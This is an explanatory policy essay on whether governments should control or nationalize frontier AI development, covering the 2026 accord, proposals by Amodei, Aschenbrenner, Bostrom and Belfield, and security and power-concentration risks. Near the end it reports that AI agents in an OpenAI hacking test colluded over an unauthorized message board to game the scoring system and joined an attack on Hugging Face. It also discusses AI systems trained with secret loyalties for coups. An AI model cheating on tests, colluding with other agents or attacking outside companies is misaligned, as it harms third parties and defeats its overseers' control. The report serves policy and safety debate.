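On 29 September Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January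 2027.

The Accord covers more of a company's work than the release controls do, because auditors and safety teams can examine how a developer works before it has a product to sell. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would break its promise but not the law. The government could still punish it, for example by making its next release difficult, so companies may be under more pressure to comply than the word "voluntary" suggests.

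In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asks Congress for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading developers, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

Amodei's plan would let the government block a model's training, before the model exists. Existing controls mostly apply later, when a company sells or exports a model. By then the company has already spent the money to train it, and its own staff can use it.

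David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Big developers could afford evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a start-up. But the power to block training would first affect the companies training the most powerful models, including Anthropic.

### Stopping a model and ordering one

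The government has shown that it can stop or delay a release within days, but not that it can direct a private company's research or make the company build something it refuses to build. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but when Anthropic refused, he excluded the company instead. Anthropic lost business but kept its two limits.

The Pentagon still got most of what it wanted, because it could buy from other companies. Rozenshtein reports that other leading developers had already accepted its terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. When several companies have models of similar quality, a government can usually find one that agrees, so it doesn't have to test whether it can compel one that refuses.

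Excluding a supplier works less well when no other supplier has an equally good product. In April, about a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, the hacking-capable model that also worried Chinese officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA soon began using it, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Lin's temporary order then protected Anthropic from the wider ban, so the agencies were free to use Mythos, but they evidently also thought it was worth having.

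The threat of exclusion could also influence research without any order. A developer that wants military contracts might decide not to train a model to refuse certain tasks, or might drop a safety project that officials dislike. It would have nothing to challenge in court, and outsiders might never learn it had changed its plans. Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement concerns this kind of pressure. It would be hard to measure how common this is, because companies have little reason to admit to it.

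A war would probably give the government more power over AI companies. The appeals court gave weight to an active conflict when it refused to suspend the designation in April, and DuPont twice accepted work it did not want when the country was at war. In wartime, a judge might well uphold an order to supply an existing model without contractual limits. Even then, the government would find it harder to force a company to retrain a model. It would need a court to accept that the Act covers new products, and it would depend on the company's engineers, who could resign or quietly do the work badly.

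## Should governments take over frontier AI development?

Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but admitted he did not know whether nationalization would happen. He made the remark early in 2026, around the time the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model. Others have firmer views but disagree about what a takeover should involve, with proposals ranging from a secret national project to a public shareholding in companies that otherwise operate as before.

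### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government takeover in June 2024. In "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think the government had to own the companies, which could work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies.

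He called this a forecast, but he also gave reasons for wanting it. He thought no private company could protect its weights from Chinese intelligence, and that only the government could provide the necessary vetting, monitoring and physical protection. He also thought elected governments should command the most powerful weapons. He wrote that special arrangements for governing AI companies had "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently meaning OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

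Aschenbrenner's last reason was that regulation would be too slow for urgent decisions. He imagined officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, just as intelligence reports arrived that China had stolen the weights. He was not confident that a government project would make such decisions well, but he thought start-ups would do worse.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) quotes the recommendation as a sign that the government may want more control over AI.

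In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), who is more worried about American billionaires than about China, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. Because the public cannot see inside the companies, it cannot tell whether their warnings of extinction are sincere or meant to impress investors before a share sale. He also attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would have regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman takes this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product in advance does not excuse smaller harms. But he has a point that a company should not choose the threshold for its own products.

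Others on the left care mostly about who gets the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, asks who will own and benefit from the technology. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that humanity's collective work built AI, and that if taxpayers rescue the industry in a crash, they should own it. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, also link public ownership to a loss of investor confidence.

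Jacobin also published two objections to nationalizing AI. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites can control a publicly owned technology too. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is built to make labor cheaper and that changing its owner would not alter that.

### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both government ownership of AI companies and milder versions such as government shareholdings. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a process of discovery in which many firms should try because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. He adds that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. He argues that a government that owned AI companies would have to decide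 which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and that firms would compete for its favor. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer's argument works best against government shareholdings, which are a real possibility. Fortune (2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration already has stakes in 20 private companies, and Thierer mentions reports of talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, objects that a government with shares would want profits from companies it is supposed to regulate (Fortune, 2026). An agency in that position would have a reason to approve a risky release. Thierer's point about discovery is less persuasive to people who think the next discovery could be catastrophic, because they want fewer experiments at the frontier.

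Some critics of Aschenbrenner's essay argued from history that the US government mostly buys the technologies its military depends on, such as electricity, steel, computers and the internet, from private suppliers. It protects a bomber by keeping the last steps of design and assembly secret, without taking over the steel mills. These critics see nuclear weapons as the exception and consider an AI model closer to electricity, because it becomes a weapon only after an army adds its own data and tools.

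Britain and France nationalized their electricity industries in the 1940s. The US government ran the country's railroads for about two years from the end of 1917, and its telephone network for about a year. But the American takeovers were temporary wartime measures, which suggests that another would be most likely during a war. The comparison between AI and electricity has weakened since 2024, because the best models now need much less added to them. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, worried Chinese officials in the form Anthropic built, before any army had turned it into a weapon.

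### Bostrom's shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an alternative to nationalization in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more listed companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. Even China could invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government would still regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing a dangerous product, but would promise not to seize them.

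Bostrom wants to make that promise hard to break. The company could keep some data centers and model weights abroad, so that a seizure would capture only part of its assets. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to the data centers, so that the centers would stop working if enough of those governments withheld their signals.

Bostrom also challenges the idea that state ownership is fairer. He compares state and private ownership with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, shared a state project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership, which is slightly less unequal.

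This result is weaker than it looks because it assumes that shares in an AGI company would be spread as widely as shares in general. Founders and early investors usually keep large stakes, and Bostrom himself notes that a few people control Alphabet and Meta. An American with no savings has a vote but no shares. Under Bostrom's model, foreigners without savings would have neither unless a government or charity invested for them.

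The protections against seizure also have drawbacks. Storing weights in several countries gives spies more places to steal them, and an American president would have to accept that foreign governments, acting together, could switch off data centers that the military might need. Bostrom expects rivals to keep their own AI projects even if they can invest in the American company, and hopes only that a stake in it would make them a little less desperate to win.

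### Soft nationalization and an allied project

Soft nationalization falls between private ownership and a takeover. A government gains control over a company's decisions without buying it. (Thierer uses "soft" differently, to refer to government shareholdings.) Officials might station staff inside a developer, require approval for large training runs, or insist on a say in who runs the company. They could add powers as the danger grew and remove them if it passed.

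This approach avoids a huge purchase and keeps the engineers with their employers, but nobody has to decide openly how far it should go. Congress debated the Atomic Energy Act for months and published the result, whereas the 2026 controls on AI releases grew out of a voluntary framework whose details officials would not disclose. If a model the government had informally cleared later did serious damage, the company and the government could each blame the other.

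In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. It would be based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft for the United States and allies that share the cost and get different levels of access. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model as a trial, and expand if the trial went well. Other Western projects could join later. The US government would make most of the decisions, but allies and companies could object or leave.

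Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities. Private projects come last for legitimacy, security and safety, but first for feasibility. A national project comes first for security and last for avoiding rivalry, war and misuse. The allied partnership comes first on everything except security, where it is second, and feasibility, where it is last. These rankings are his own judgment, and he says the field has no consensus. He also admits the F-35 program is notorious for delays and overspending.

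He thought full nationalization very unlikely, partly because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions. That reason has since become stronger. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion, about a fifth of annual federal spending. Taking the companies for less would bring years of lawsuits.

### The predictions of 2024

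Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his predictions, so it is possible to check some of them.

| Aschenbrenner's prediction | State of affairs in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2025 or 2026, AI outdoes people with doctorates at solving problems | Held; OpenAI's o3 beat such experts on science questions in 2025 |
| AI gives a frightening demonstration, such as hacking on its own | Held in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company |
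| Around 2026 or 2027, Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | Held early; the Commission recommended one in 2024 |
| The discovery of Chinese spies in the AI companies causes a stir | No such discovery has become public |
| Congress provides trillions for chips and power | Has not happened; private companies are paying |
| Openly published models are a couple of years behind | Wrong; the gap is less than a year |
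| The companies merge and a government project starts between late 2026 and 2028 | Has not happened, but the period has just begun |

He was right that AI would advance quickly and that the government would become much more involved, but so far he has been wrong about the form that involvement would take. The US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, but the companies still compete, hire and borrow as separate businesses. Critics who predicted in 2024 that the government would gain influence gradually were more accurate about the past year. Belfield's allied project has not started either.

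### Would state control improve security?

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on how to run a national project, says that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. The report treats this as a reason for the government to step in. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a spy could learn a great deal without taking them.

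The companies did need help with security. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND, on which a developer needs level four or five to resist a determined state. In 2024 no company had reached even level three, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

Reaching the top security levels would require intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel, and work in cramped, windowless rooms without personal phones. A company that did this alone would lose staff to its rivals. It might also break the law, because an American employer generally cannot turn away foreign citizens unless the government requires it. So the government has to be involved, but it could impose the same rules on every developer and help pay for them without taking over the companies. Private contractors ran America's atomic plants with employees who had passed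 FBI checks.

State command did not keep the bomb's secrets from Soviet spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, argue that a single project would give attackers fewer targets. That seems right for model weights, though a spy who got into the only project would find everything in one place. Government help would probably improve security a lot, and ownership would add little beyond that.

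### Would a state project cut fewer corners?

A company that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. Aschenbrenner wants the option to "spend some of our lead" on safety. He thinks competing companies are unlikely to do this unless somebody coordinates them.

However, a state project can also have rivals. The Commission wanted a program "dedicated to racing", and the bomb projects show how such pressure can affect decisions. Soviet officials timed deadlines to Stalin's birthday and, in 1949, risked workers' health to save reactor fuel. The Americans also had a political deadline, Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, and they tested their first bomb the day before the conference opened. But the Army shut down a Hanford reactor to preserve it in 1946, when the war was over and no other country had a bomb. The government owned the American project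 in both periods, so the difference came from the urgency.

An American project would therefore be more careful only if its leaders believed they had time, and they may not have much. The best Chinese model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so the three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example would use up nearly half the lead. Hadshar and Davidson cannot say how China would respond to a merger. A faster American project might widen the lead enough for its leaders to relax, or it might frighten China into speeding up.

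*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a US national project and lightly regulated companies. It rates the national project as better at preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals, since fewer people would have access to the models, but as carrying a higher risk of war and lasting dictatorship. These ratings are judgments from an institute that expects superintelligence to be fatal by default.

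A government can slow several companies at once without merging them. The waiting period Amodei proposes would apply to all the leading American developers, so none would lose ground to another by obeying it. Neither the waiting period nor a merger would slow developers in China.

Bostrom accepts that written rules might be too slow if AI began to improve very quickly. He suggests that a government task force could meet regularly with a company, or that the government could station officials inside it. Either arrangement would give the government some of the speed that Aschenbrenner wants. It would also require officials who understood the technology well enough to overrule the people who built it.

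### Would one project be too powerful?

Aschenbrenner wants superintelligence to be under the same kind of command as nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that in the United States the president alone decides whether to launch those weapons. Some members of Congress want more than one person to approve a first strike, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the current rule.

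Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies have misdirected AI policy. The harm from releasing an AI model comes later, when people misuse it, whereas a nuclear launch can kill millions of people within half an hour. Nothing in the history of nuclear weapons resembles giving the public a powerful tool that its users can improve. She does find the analogy useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of a company.

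Aschenbrenner reasonably answers that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, and that nobody proposes giving private companies nuclear weapons as a further check. He would also have the Senate confirm the AI project's senior officials, to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Roosevelt hid even from Vice President Truman.

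But AI could weaken those restraints. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use AI to seize power. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse. AI systems that did those jobs might be loyal only to the person at the top. Somebody could also train a secret loyalty into a system before others rely on it. Or a few people might keep the best AI capabilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves. Forethought, the research organization that published the report, thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

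A single state project would concentrate frontier AI development in one organization, and no competitor could match its systems. If several companies have similar models, a plotter at one of them faces others with comparable tools. That protection is limited, because a few insiders at one company could give a model a secret loyalty, and some founders answer to hardly anyone.

Competition may also do more to protect the public from a company than from the government. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, rivals accepted them, so the Pentagon lost very little. But Anthropic could still refuse publicly and go to court. An office inside a state project would have had no contract to refuse, and its staff might have broken secrecy laws by complaining.

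Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which is impossible if there is only one national project. They also advise auditing systems for secret loyalties and sharing access among several groups, which could be done with one national project or several suppliers. Bostrom's model relies on a similar division of power, since the company and the government could each block the other.

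In a summary for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether merging Western AI projects would be good or bad, but guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. That guess seems right for peacetime. Dividing development among a handful of firms is not a very good safeguard, but a single project would remove it without replacing it unless Congress and the courts had real access to the project.

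### Agreements and what outsiders can see

One argument for state projects is that they would be easier to limit by treaty. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, each government owned all of its own missiles. Two governments with one AI project each could agree on a pause and order it the same day, without having to compensate shareholders.

Governments can also sign agreements that cover private companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants. An AI agreement could work the same way if each government had a law that let it inspect data centers and stop a training run. The United States has no such law for AI, so an American promise would depend on the companies' cooperation. Either state ownership or legislation would fix that quickly.

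A national project could make an agreement harder to reach. Belfield expects other states to see such a project as a threat, because a single leader could secretly decide to use it against them. An allied project would be less threatening, since its leader would have to persuade several governments and companies to join an attack. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run would begin, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. They could share some of that information with a rival without giving away the model.

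State projects can be very secret, which makes trust harder. In July 1949 American intelligence gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the next month. Decree 9887 had barred outsiders from asking about the Soviet project, and a modern government could do the same for an AI program.

Unlike a secret government program, a listed company has to publish its accounts and warn investors about its main risks. Bostrom lists this disclosure and whistleblower protection among the reasons AI companies have preferred to stay private. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share listing, warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

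Still, listed companies write their accounts for investors. The accounts show what a company spent on chips, but a Chinese official can't tell from them what it is training or whether it has stopped. Google and Meta have been listed for years, and Epoch AI still has to guess how much compute their AI labs use. Listed companies are easier to observe than a secret state project, but an agreement would need inspectors in either case. The inspectors would at least know where to go, because the largest data centers are too big and use too much electricity to hide easily.

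### Where the bomb analogy stops

Every argument so far about who should command AI assumes that someone can command it. Unlike a bomb, which stays where its owner puts it and does nothing until someone sets it off, an AI agent chooses its own steps toward a goal and may choose steps its owner did not want.

OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry into what happened by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Between 7 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The agents'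 most common reason was to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it.

The agents were not trying to seize power, and the investigators found that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The test was also unusual because it told models to hack. But no one at OpenAI ordered the attack, and the agents decided on their own to cooperate. If the US government had owned OpenAI that week, the agents would have had the same goal, and the Army would have been responsible for an attack on a private company.

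A rule about releases would not have prevented this, because most of the activity came from an internal model and the agents were working inside OpenAI. To catch such behavior, somebody has to watch models during training and testing and be able to stop them.

State control could make outside scrutiny of that work harder. According to beSpacific's copy of the report's opening (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI decided what they could examine. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and an earlier period in which agents had used similar message boards. The inquiry was narrow, but it was public within two months. If the work had been part of a secret national project, the government could have classified the whole episode, and the rival state most worried by it might have heard only rumors.

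Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, but lists safeguards for a centralized project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse a new training run. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a dissenting employee could argue their case anonymously through a representative. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Most of these safeguards would be just as useful in a private company, where directors and investors now decide how much power such a board gets.

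Barnett and Scher would rather prepare for an international halt. They want governments to build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development before agreeing to use them. They acknowledge that this would be hard to set up, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy. Governments would need to know where the large chip clusters are and be able to shut them down, including their own.
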